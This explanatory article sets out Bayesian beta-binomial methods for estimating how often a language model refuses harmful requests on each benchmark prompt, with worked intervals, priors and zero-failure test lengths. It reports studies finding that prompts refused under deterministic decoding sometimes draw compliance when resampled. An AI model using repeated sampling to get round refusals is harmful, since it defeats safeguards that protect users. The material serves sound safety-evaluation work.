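# Estimating how often a language model shows a behaviour on each test input: the Bayesian beta-binomial method

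## Why one input has a rate and not a single result

The Bayesian beta-binomial method estimates how often a language model shows some behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, on each prompt in a test set. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and full compliance on the next. An evaluator therefore sends each prompt many times and counts how many runs show the behaviour. The method uses this count to calculate a probability distribution over the behaviour's unknown long-run frequency on that prompt. It then combines the distributions for all the prompts into estimates for the whole test set, such as how many prompts the model refuses more than 95% of the time.

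Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the simplest case of this method in the eighteenth century. The general version, now a standard textbook example, uses a binomial model for the count and a beta distribution as the starting assumption about the frequency. Its use for this purpose is recent. *Bayesian Evaluation of Blackbox LLM Behavior*, by Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, was presented at a 2025 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and appeared as a preprint that November. It included two preliminary case studies. One measured refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and the other measured preferences between two models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. An extended version in 2026 added a way to choose which prompt to run next as results come in. It also covered agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps,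 using tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household, and GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A separate rule, called the decoding method, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

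Suppose that after a risky request the model gives probability 0.6 to "Sorry" as the first token, 0.3 to "Sure" and 0.1 to "First". (A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, but three are enough for this example.) Direct sampling draws from these probabilities without changing them, so about six runs in ten start with "Sorry".

Most decoding methods adjust the odds first. The commonest adjustment is temperature. The model's raw output is a score $u_i$ for each token $i$, and the temperature $t$ enters where the scores become probabilities:

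$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the original probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and higher ones bring the probabilities closer together. In the example, the probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.47 at a temperature of 2.

Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.9, this drops "First" and raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.6 to 0.67.

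Deterministic decoding, often called greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Here it opens with "Sorry" every time.

The most probable token is often not the best one, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. When they searched for the most probable continuation of a news story, the model GPT-2 Large got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, because each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable. Sampling from the full list of tokens gave incoherent text, because the tens of thousands of improbable tokens are together probable enough that one of them is chosen fairly often. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling as a compromise between the two methods. GPT-2 is now a very old model, but temperature and nucleus sampling are still ordinary settings, so people normally use language models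 with some randomness.

### From a piece of text to a rate

An outside evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, not this machinery. The evaluator is usually testing a hosted service, which includes more than the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers for cyber and biology misuse that run while the model generates output and can block or refuse a request. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes safety classifiers on Fable 5.1 that can decline a request, after which the developer may pass it to another model. A refusal can therefore come from the model or from a filter around it. Here, "system" means the model together with its settings, tools and filters.

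An input is one fixed prompt or task from the benchmark. A generation is one output that the system produces for an input. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, labels each generation 1 if the behaviour of interest occurred and 0 if it did not. The behaviour rate of an input, written θ, is the probability that a new generation for that input gets the label 1.

Because the labels are only ever 0 or 1, the behaviour rate is also the expected label, the average over every output $y$ that the system might produce, weighted by how probable each one is:

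$$\theta = \sum_y P(y \mid \text{input}) \times \text{label}(y)$$

If every text in the example that opens with "Sorry" refuses and every other text complies, then θ for refusal is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, it would be 0.78 with the same model and prompt. The rate therefore depends on the input, the system and the judge, including any mistakes the judge makes. Nobody can calculate the sum directly for a real system, because there are far too many possible outputs to list and the evaluator generally does not know their probabilities. Instead, the evaluator can run the input repeatedly and count how often the behaviour occurs.

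### What one run leaves out

If an evaluator sends an input once and the model refuses, the label is 1 whether the input's behaviour rate, here its chance of a refusal, is 0.99 or 0.6. The single refusal is only weak evidence for the higher rate, because it is about 1.65 times as likely at 0.99 as at 0.6. But if people send the request a thousand times, the model will fail to refuse about 10 times at a rate of 0.99 and about 400 times at a rate of 0.6. Ten runs would separate the two rates fairly well, since the chance of ten refusals in a row is about 90% at 0.99 and about 0.6% at 0.6.

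Running every input once gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate across a benchmark, though a noisy one if the benchmark is small. But it doesn't show how much the rate varies between inputs. A hundred inputs that each have a refusal rate of 0.8 will produce about 80 refusals on a single pass, and so will a hundred inputs of which 80 always draw a refusal and 20 never do. A developer deciding what to fix would want to know which case they have.

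The method is needed because many real inputs have rates between 0 and 1, so one run each is not enough. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives some idea of how many. Larsen sent each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times to each of four fairly small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once.

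Part of that variation comes from changing the temperature, which in the terms above means comparing different systems, so the figures for a single temperature are more relevant. At temperature 1.0, five runs disagreed on 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts. Five runs will also miss many prompts whose results can vary, since an input with a refusal rate of 0.99 gives five straight refusals 95% of the time. However, some of the changes reflect an inconsistent judge, and a shift from refusal to partial compliance is less alarming than a shift to full compliance.

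The unstable prompts also clustered by subject. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed on a label. Under this definition, 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Larsen assigned the subjects by keyword, so the groups are rough. A single average over all 876 prompts would not show this difference between subjects.

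### What deterministic decoding measures

Evaluators can remove the noise by switching off the randomness. *Leak@k* (2025), which studies whether models trained to forget sensitive information have actually done so, notes that most evaluations of this kind use deterministic decoding because it is reproducible.

Deterministic decoding forces every behaviour rate to 0 or 1. In the toy example, it gives a refusal rate of 1, whereas the same model has a rate of 0.6 under direct sampling. It would also give 1 if "Sorry" had a probability of 0.99. This result is correct for a product that takes the most probable token at every step, but it doesn't measure the rate for a product that samples. Repeating the run doesn't help, because every repeat in principle produces the same output.

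In practice, results are not perfectly reproducible even at temperature 0. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts changed label across seeds at this setting, and attributes this to small differences in floating-point arithmetic on the graphics processors and to the judge. Sampling has a larger effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, a single run matched the label from many runs 98.7% of the time under deterministic decoding and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0.

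In two studies, deterministic decoding tended to make models look better than sampling did. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reports that deterministic decoding scored higher than sampling on most of the benchmarks it covers, though not on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that deterministic decoding understates how much toxic text models produce. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) found that even a modest number of sampled generations gave a closer estimate of a model's probability of answering correctly than deterministic decoding did, although a single sampled generation was unstable.

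Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly for refusals in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, and selected the prompts that each model refused under deterministic decoding. They then sampled ten responses to each of those prompts at several temperatures, and three judge models classified each response as a refusal or not by majority vote. At temperature 1.0, between 94.0% and 99.7% of the sampled responses were refusals, depending on the model and the dataset. At temperature 2.0, the range was 84.0% to 97.9%, with an average of 91.9%.

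The share of prompts that ever produced a non-refusal is less reassuring than those percentages. Of the prompts refused under deterministic decoding, between 3% and 17%, depending on the model, gave at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples at temperature 1.0. At temperature 2.0, between 14.5% and 38% did.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the larger numbers. Howard and colleagues counted incoherent text as a lost refusal when computing the 91.9%, so the shortfall is partly incoherent text rather than compliance. A temperature of 2.0 is also high, and the results at 1.0, where the gap is smaller but still clear, are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

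Outside evaluators may not be able to change the sampling settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature or top-p value developers send. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, shows the small model gpt-5-nano rejecting every temperature except the default of 1. With systems like these, evaluators can learn about the output only by sampling repeatedly.

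### Describing uncertainty about a rate

Suppose an evaluator runs an input ten times and the model refuses every time. The simplest estimate of the behaviour rate is 1, but this is uncertain, because a rate of 0.95 would produce ten refusals in a row about 60% of the time. The evaluator needs a way to say how plausible each possible rate is.

A probability distribution describes what the evaluator knows about the behaviour rate. It can be drawn as a curve over the line from 0 to 1, highest above the rates that seem most likely, with a total area of 1 underneath. The area under the curve over any stretch of the line is the probability that the true rate lies in that stretch. The behaviour rate is also a probability, but it is a fact about the system, namely how often it refuses this input. The curve gets narrower as the evaluator collects more runs, while the rate stays the same.

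The prior is the curve before the evaluator has counted any generations. A flat prior treats all rates as equally likely. A prior with extra weight near 0 and 1 suits an evaluator who expects the model to refuse most inputs either nearly always or hardly ever. The posterior is the curve after the count, and it combines the prior with what was counted. The prior can change the posterior considerably when there are few generations, but it has little effect when there are many. The method uses priors from the beta family of curves, which keeps the calculation very short.

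A credible interval is a range that contains the rate with a stated probability, according to the posterior. Starting from a flat prior, ten refusals in ten runs give a 95% credible interval from 0.76 to 1. Although the observed refusal rate is 1, the evidence so far is quite compatible with a system that complies with this request one time in ten.

Each input in the benchmark has its own rate and its own posterior. The method treats the benchmark as a fixed list of inputs and models only the randomness in the outputs, not in the choice of inputs. If an evaluator ran every input a million times, almost no uncertainty about their rates would remain, but there could still be a lot of uncertainty about the rate for a prompt that is not on the list.

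## From a count to a distribution over the rate

Suppose an evaluator sends one harmful request to a system 50 times, and the judge labels 47 of the outputs as refusals, an observed fraction of 0.94. To get the posterior, the method combines the prior with the probability of 47 refusals at each possible rate.

### The update

Write r for the number of generations labelled 1 and n for the total, so that here r = 47 and n = 50. The calculation assumes that every generation for the input has the same chance θ of the label 1, and that one generation's label has no influence on another's. Any particular sequence of r ones and n − r zeros then has probability $\theta^r(1-\theta)^{n-r}$. The three non-refusals can fall among the 50 runs in 19,600 different ways, and adding up the sequences gives the binomial distribution:

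$$P(r \mid \theta) = \binom{n}{r}\,\theta^r(1-\theta)^{n-r}$$

For 47 refusals in 50, this comes to 0.23 at a rate of 0.94, 0.14 at 0.9, 0.012 at 0.99 and 0.004 at 0.8. Statisticians call these values likelihoods. The count is about 19 times as likely at a rate of 0.94 as at 0.99, but a likelihood is not yet a probability for the rate itself. Bayes' rule supplies that by multiplying the likelihood by the height of the prior at each rate, then rescaling so that the total area is 1:

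$$p(\theta \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int_0^1 P(r \mid t)\,p(t)\,dt}$$

With an arbitrary prior, a computer would have to do the integral numerically. The beta family makes this unnecessary. A Beta(α, β) distribution, with α and β both positive, has the density

$$p(\theta) = \frac{\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B(α, β), the beta function, is the constant that makes the area equal 1. If α and β are both 1, the curve is flat. If both are below 1, it rises towards each end and forms a U. The prior and the likelihood contain the same two factors, θ and 1 − θ, so multiplying them just adds the exponents:

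$$\theta^{r}(1-\theta)^{n-r} \times \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1} = \theta^{\alpha+r-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta+n-r-1}$$

The constants in front don't depend on θ, so they cancel in the rescaling. The posterior is therefore another beta distribution, Beta(α + r, β + n − r). A prior is called conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family, as it does here.

The evaluator therefore updates the prior by adding the number of refusals to α and the number of non-refusals to β. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), 47 refusals and 3 non-refusals give a posterior of Beta(48, 4). With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), they give Beta(47.5, 3.5). An evaluator who runs 20 generations on Monday and 30 on Tuesday can use Monday's posterior as Tuesday's prior, and will get the same final posterior as from updating on all 50 at once.

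Because α and β are added to the real counts, they behave like earlier observations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret a beta prior as equivalent to having already seen α occurrences in α + β trials. The uniform prior then contributes one imaginary refusal and one imaginary non-refusal, and the Jeffreys prior contributes half of each. This interpretation fits the posterior mean better than the posterior peak, because under the uniform prior the peak stays at the observed rate of exactly 0.94.

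### The mean, the variance and the interval

The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two. For the posterior this is (α + r)/(α + β + n), which is also a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed fraction:

$$E[\theta \mid r] = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha+\beta+n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \;+\; \frac{n}{\alpha+\beta+n}\cdot\frac{r}{n}$$

Under the uniform prior, the prior mean of 0.5 has a weight of 2/52 and the observed rate of 0.94 has a weight of 50/52, so the posterior mean is 0.923. Under the Jeffreys prior, the prior mean has a weight of 1/51, so the posterior mean is 0.931. Both posterior means are below 0.94 because both priors have a mean of 0.5.

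If μ is the posterior mean, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid r) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\alpha+\beta+n+1}$$

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.037 under the uniform prior and 0.035 under the Jeffreys prior. Halving the standard deviation takes roughly four times as many generations.

A 95% credible interval usually leaves out 2.5% of the area at each end of the posterior. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) writes this equal-tailed interval with the beta quantile function, which returns the rate below which a given share of the area lies. Most statistical software has this function, and so does Excel, where BETA.INV(0.025, 48, 4) gives the lower end for 47 refusals in 50 under the uniform prior. The full interval is 0.838 to 0.978 under that prior and 0.848 to 0.983 under the Jeffreys prior.

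The formula in most introductory textbooks, often called the Wald interval, is the observed fraction plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the same data, it gives 0.874 to 1.006, which includes impossible rates above 1. If the model refuses all 50 times, both ends of the interval are 1, so it has zero width.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this formula is unreliable even with a lot of data. Its coverage is how often the interval would contain the true proportion over many repeats of the experiment. With a true proportion of 0.005, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval rises slowly to 0.945 at 591 trials, then drops to 0.792 at 592. The same would happen for a refusal rate of 0.995, because swapping refusals and non-refusals doesn't change the coverage. For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys interval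 or the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula that gives similar results.

Credible intervals don't guarantee coverage. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) notes that Bayesian intervals can have good coverage in practice, but the prior matters when the true rate is near 0 or 1. If the true refusal rate is 0.99 and the evaluator takes 50 generations, the equal-tailed interval from the uniform prior contains 0.99 about 91% of the time, because it misses whenever there are two or more non-refusals. The Jeffreys interval still contains 0.99 after two non-refusals, so it covers 0.99 about 98.6% of the time. Coverage varies irregularly with the true rate, so a comparison at one rate doesn't show which prior is better.

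Someone who needs guaranteed coverage can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which runs from 0.835 to 0.987 here. The Jeffreys interval always lies inside it, according to *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021). The guarantee makes the interval wider than it usually needs to be. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) shortens it by requiring 95% coverage only on average over the rates the user considers likely. For rates believed to be near 0 or 1, the adjusted interval had better coverage than the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals and was shorter on average. Its coverage may be poor if that belief is wrong.

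When every generation is a refusal, the equal-tailed interval cuts off the 2.5% of the area closest to 1, where the posterior is highest. It makes more sense to let the interval run up to 1 and take the full 5% from the low end. After 50 refusals in 50 generations, this gives 0.943 to 1 under the uniform prior.

### Predicting future generations

The posterior mean is also the probability that the next generation will show the behaviour. After 47 refusals in 50 generations, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.923 that the next one will be a refusal. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) recounts the most famous use of this rule, in which Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. With a uniform prior and n sunrises out of n, the probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The same formula gives 51/52, or 0.981, for 50 refusals out of 50.

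Predicting several generations takes more than the mean, because all of them share the same unknown rate. If the rate is lower than the evaluator thinks, it is lower for every future run. The prediction therefore has to average the binomial distribution for m new generations over the whole posterior. Writing a = α + r and b = β + n − r for the posterior's parameters, the chance of k occurrences in the next m generations is

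$$P(k \mid r) = \int_0^1 \binom{m}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{m-k}\,p(\theta \mid r)\,d\theta = \binom{m}{k}\frac{B(a+k,\;b+m-k)}{B(a,b)}$$

This is the beta-binomial distribution. Its mean is mμ, as for a binomial distribution with the rate fixed at μ, but its variance is larger by a factor of (a + b + m)/(a + b + 1). After 47 refusals in 50 under the uniform prior, the prediction for the next 100 runs is 92.3 refusals with a standard deviation of 4.5. Treating 0.923 as the known rate would give the same mean and a standard deviation of 2.7.

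The difference also matters for an input that has never failed. After 50 refusals in 50 under the uniform prior, the chance of another refusal is 51/52. If that refusal happens, the evaluator has seen 51 out of 51 and the chance of the next is 52/53, and so on. The chance of 100 more refusals without a failure is

$$\frac{51}{52}\times\frac{52}{53}\times\cdots\times\frac{150}{151} = \frac{51}{151} \approx 0.34$$

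because every number between 51 and 151 cancels. So a perfect record over 50 runs still leaves about a two-in-three chance of at least one failure in the next 100. Raising 0.981 to the hundredth power gives 0.14, which is too pessimistic, because it ignores the possibility that the rate is well above its mean. Taking the observed fraction of 1 at face value would predict no failures at all.

Which summary to use depends on the question, and a cautious choice for one question can be reckless for another. For the probability of a single future event, the posterior mean is the right summary. Winkler and colleagues give a medical example, in which a newborn girl was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. A common shortcut, the Rule of Three, takes 3/n as a 95% upper limit on a rate after n trials with no occurrences. Using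 this limit as the test's false-positive rate gave a probability of 0.018 that the baby had the disorder. Using the mean of a posterior based on the test's record and on expert advice gave 0.053, almost three times as high. The upper limit made the disorder look less likely because it was a deliberately high estimate of the false-positive rate.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against another misuse, which is taking 3 as an upper limit for the number of events in future trials. The rule limits the underlying rate, but actual counts also vary by chance. Under the uniform prior, after 50 refusals in 50 runs, the chance of more than three failures in the next 50 is 5.6%, slightly above the 5% that the rule seems to imply.

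The name "beta-binomial" can refer to a model or a distribution. Longjohn and colleagues use "beta-binomial model" for the setup in this section, a binomial count with a beta prior on its rate. In that model, the distribution over the rate is a beta distribution, which covers every value between 0 and 1. The beta-binomial distribution covers whole numbers of occurrences, such as 0 to 100 refusals. With the prior's α and β in place of a and b, the same formula gives the counts that evaluators should expect before running anything, so they can test the prior against data.

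### Choosing the prior

Longjohn and colleagues used different priors in their two case studies. They chose the uniform prior for preferences between two models because they had little idea which model would win on a given question. They chose the Jeffreys prior for refusals because they weakly expected each request to have a very high or very low refusal rate.

The Jeffreys prior comes from a general rule for building priors that lead to the same answers however the rate is expressed, for instance as a probability or as odds. It was not designed specifically for refusals. Its U shape is fairly gentle. It puts 29% of its area below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10% for the uniform prior, but 59% still lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

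The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), is the limiting case of the U shape. It adds no imaginary observations, so its posterior mean is exactly the observed fraction. But it is improper, meaning the area under its curve is infinite, and the posterior is improper too if all the generations have the same label. An informative prior instead uses knowledge about the input. For example, an evaluator who thinks that results from an earlier version of the system are as informative as 19 refusals in 20 runs could use Beta(19, 1).

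The table shows what each prior gives after 47 refusals in 50, and after 50 in 50.

| Prior | Mean, 47 of 50 | 95% interval, 47 of 50 | Mean, 50 of 50 | 95% lower limit, 50 of 50 | Chance of 100 more refusals after 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.923 | 0.838 to 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.943 | 0.34 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.931 | 0.848 to 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.58 |
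| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 0.940 | 0.860 to 0.987 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Informative, Beta(19, 1) | 0.943 | 0.878 to 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.958 | 0.41 |

The priors give roughly similar predictions when the data contain three failures, but very different ones when the data contain none. With no failures, the Jeffreys prior, which supposedly contains almost no information, gives a lower expected failure rate than the informative prior that includes 19 earlier refusals. This happens because the only failures in the calculation are then the β imaginary ones from the prior. The expected failure rate is β/(α + β + n), where β is 0.5 for the Jeffreys prior and 1 for the other two.

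More generations shrink the absolute size of this disagreement but not its relative size. After 1,000 refusals in 1,000 generations, the expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 under the uniform prior and 1 in 2,000 under the Jeffreys prior. If the system will receive the request a million times, the expected number of failures is about 1,000 under the uniform prior and about 500 under the Jeffreys prior.

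Statisticians have not agreed on a default prior for cases where no failures are observed. Tuyl and colleagues show that the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner are the only common vague priors that conform with the Rule of Three. For 50 trials, the rule's upper limit on the failure rate is 0.06, while the uniform prior gives 0.057 and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.038. Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior for general use. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys interval, but they judge it by coverage and length over a wide range of rates, not by its behaviour when no failures are observed.

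Winkler and colleagues reject the search for a neutral prior here. They argue that when the common choices give conflicting answers, none of them is really noninformative, and the analyst should use what is known. Their example is a new contrast agent for radiology, with no serious reactions in 167 patients. They took the old agent's reaction rate of 0.15% as the prior mean for the new agent and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%, which gives a prior of Beta(0.042, 27.96). The resulting 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the Rule of Three.

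The argument is convincing when the earlier evidence is good, but in the example a prior equivalent to data from only 28 patients lowered the limit by a factor of 16. In a safety evaluation, the people who know most about a system are often its developers, who have an interest in the result, and last year's refusals may be poor evidence about this year's model. An evaluator who uses an informative prior should probably also publish the result under the uniform prior.

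A beta prior is continuous, so it gives zero probability to any single rate, including exactly 1. No number of refusals can then make the probability that the system always refuses greater than zero. Costa explains that Harold Jeffreys dealt with this by putting half of the prior probability on exactly 1 and spreading the rest evenly from 0 to 1. If the behaviour occurs in all n trials, the probability that the rate is exactly 1 is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.98 for 50 refusals.

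A rate of exactly 1 is hard to believe for a language model that samples its output, but more credible if a filter checks the prompt before the model sees it and blocks it every time. After 50 refusals in 50 samples, the chance that the next 100 are all refusals is 0.99 under Jeffreys's mixed prior and 0.34 under the uniform prior alone. Costa objects that the size of the lump at 1 is arbitrary and cannot be determined from the data. An evaluator who knows that such a filter exists has at least some reason to include the lump.

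### Are refusal rates really U-shaped?

The case for using the Jeffreys prior on refusals depends on most inputs having refusal rates near 0 or 1. We can test this with data from DeflectBench, a benchmark of requests to deflect a claim with a fallacy such as a personal attack. Its 1,200 inputs combine 80 claims with 15 prompt templates. Its creators sent each input five times to four models and used judge models to label the refusals.

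The next table compares the results for one of the four, GPT-5.5, with the beta-binomial predictions of three priors. The last prior, Beta(0.04, 0.04), has a much steeper U shape, with its parameters set to match the share of inputs on which all five runs agreed.

| Refusals in five runs | GPT-5.5, % of inputs | Uniform, % | Jeffreys, % | Beta(0.04, 0.04), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.1 | 16.7 | 24.6 | 46.2 |
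| 1 | 1.8 | 16.7 | 13.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 16.7 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 16.7 | 13.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 24.6 | 46.2 |

The distribution of rates is U-shaped, and far steeper than the Jeffreys prior assumes. Only 7.5% of the inputs had mixed results, whereas the Jeffreys prior predicts 51% and the uniform prior predicts 67%. Larsen's results suggest the same, since five runs at temperature 1.0 gave the same label for most prompts, even with three possible labels.

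The other models fit less well. DeepSeek V4 Pro never refused 98.4% of the inputs and refused each of the rest once in five runs, and Grok 4.3 refused even less often. The rates for these two models are concentrated near zero, so any symmetric prior is wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 39.6% of the inputs all five times, but its overall refusal rate was 47.3%. The other 7.7 percentage points must come from inputs it refused in some runs but not all. It refused each of those at most four times in five, so they make up at least 9.6% of the inputs.

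Beta(0.04, 0.04) is not a good choice for refusals, because its steepness partly reflects how the benchmark was built. GPT-5.5 refused all the requests that both mentioned a political campaign and asked for a named fallacy, but none of those that asked it to act as a debate coach. The 1,200 inputs are more like 15 cases with minor variations. A benchmark full of borderline requests would probably have more mixed results.

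Five runs per input also show very little about rates near 1, which matter most for safety. An input with a refusal rate of 0.9 still gives five refusals out of five more often than not. Yet after 50 refusals in 50 runs, the Beta(0.04, 0.04) prior gives a 96% chance of 100 more without a failure. That confidence comes almost entirely from the prior's shape above 0.95, which the five-run data barely constrain. An evaluator could instead learn the prior from more runs per input on the benchmark under test, but then each input's estimate would depend on the results for the others.

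## Judging whether one input clears a threshold

Evaluators often want a yes-or-no answer about an input, such as whether the system refuses a request more than 95% of the time. The required rate is called the threshold ν, which is 0.95 in this example. The posterior gives the probability that the input's true rate is above ν.

### The pass probability

The pass probability is the area under the posterior to the right of ν. The area to the left is the beta distribution's cumulative distribution function, F, so

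$$P(\theta > \nu \mid r) = 1 - F_{\text{Beta}}(\nu;\ \alpha + r,\ \beta + n - r)$$

This formula appears in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), by Kher, Wu and colleagues, the extended version of the study by Longjohn and colleagues. For 47 refusals in 50 under the uniform prior, the Excel formula 1-BETA.DIST(0.95, 48, 4, TRUE) gives 0.25. This input therefore has a one-in-four chance of clearing the 0.95 threshold, although its observed refusal rate of 0.94 is slightly below it.

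Under the uniform prior, the pass probability also equals a binomial probability. It is the chance of r or fewer refusals in n + 1 runs of an input whose rate is exactly ν. If all n generations are refusals, it simplifies to

$$P(\theta > \nu \mid r = n) = 1 - \nu^{\,n+1}$$

Three numbers are easy to confuse here. The required rate, ν, is the standard the system must meet. The confidence is how high the pass probability must be before the evaluator accepts the input, so it is a standard for the evidence. The observed fraction is the share of refusals in the sample. Evaluators often set both the required rate and the confidence at 95%, which makes them easier to mix up. With 49 refusals in 50, the observed fraction is 0.98, which is above the required rate. But the pass probability under the uniform prior is only 0.73, so an evaluator who demands 95% confidence can't pass the input yet.

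The table gives pass probabilities for ν = 0.95.

| Refusals | Observed fraction | Pass probability, uniform prior | Pass probability, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | none | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 50 of 50 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 49 of 50 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 48 of 50 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 47 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

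Under the uniform prior, 50 generations are too few to pass any input at 95% confidence, since even 50 refusals give only a 0.93 probability that the rate is above 0.95. An input can still fail, because with 45 or fewer refusals the probability that the rate is below 0.95 is at least 95%. Any result from 46 to 50 refusals is inconclusive.

Safety tests often use far fewer runs than this. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) imitated ordinary benchmark practice by sending about 225 prompts to four models three times each. For 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, none of the three runs failed. Three successes in three runs give a pass probability of 0.19 under the uniform prior and 0.44 under the Jeffreys prior. Broadwater also tried more runs and found that the estimated failure rates of most prompts stabilised only after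 about 20 to 50 samples. That many samples are enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, but not for much confidence that the success rate exceeds 0.95.

### How long an unbroken run must be

If the system never fails to refuse, the number of generations needed for a given confidence c follows from the formula above. Setting 1 − ν^(n+1) to at least c and solving for n gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln \nu} - 1$$

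For ν = 0.95 and c = 0.95, the right-hand side is 57.4, so the evaluator needs 58 refusals in a row. The Jeffreys prior has no equally simple formula, but software gives a pass probability of 0.949 after 37 refusals and 0.952 after 38, so 38 are enough.

A frequentist test, which uses no prior, needs 59 refusals in a row. An input with a rate of 0.95 has a 4.8% chance of producing them, and an input with a lower rate has a smaller chance. An evaluator who requires 59 straight refusals therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing an input with a rate below 0.95. Engineers call this zero-failure testing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes it as a well-established technique, typically applied in mechanical and electrical engineering.

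A single non-refusal makes the test much longer, raising the total number of generations needed to 92 under the uniform prior, 77 under the Jeffreys prior and 93 for the frequentist test.

The next table shows the unbroken run needed for 95% confidence at other thresholds.

| Threshold ν | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Frequentist test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 28 | 18 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 58 | 38 | 59 |
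| 0.99 | 298 | 191 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,994 | 1,920 | 2,995 |

As ν approaches 1, the required run is about 3/(1 − ν) for the uniform prior and the frequentist test, and about 1.9/(1 − ν) for the Jeffreys prior. Adding a nine to the threshold, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, therefore takes about ten times as many generations. Raising the confidence adds far fewer. Under the uniform prior, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% at ν = 0.95 increases the run from 58 to 89, whereas raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 at 95% confidence increases it to 298.

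### Why the prior matters so much here

Almost all of the disagreement between the two priors comes from their starting odds. Before any data, the odds that the rate exceeds 0.95 are 1 to 19 under the uniform prior and about 1 to 6 under the Jeffreys prior. Ten refusals in ten then multiply the odds by about 14 under both priors, and 50 in 50 multiply them by about 240 under the uniform prior and 250 under the Jeffreys prior.

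A steeper prior can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to pass an input. The Beta(0.04, 0.04) prior, which roughly matched GPT-5.5's refusals on DeflectBench, has 45% of its area above 0.95. Under this prior, five refusals in five runs give a pass probability of 0.956, so the evaluator could pass the input at 95% confidence after five runs instead of 58. But the DeflectBench results are weak evidence about rates near 1, so most of that confidence comes from an assumption built into the prior.

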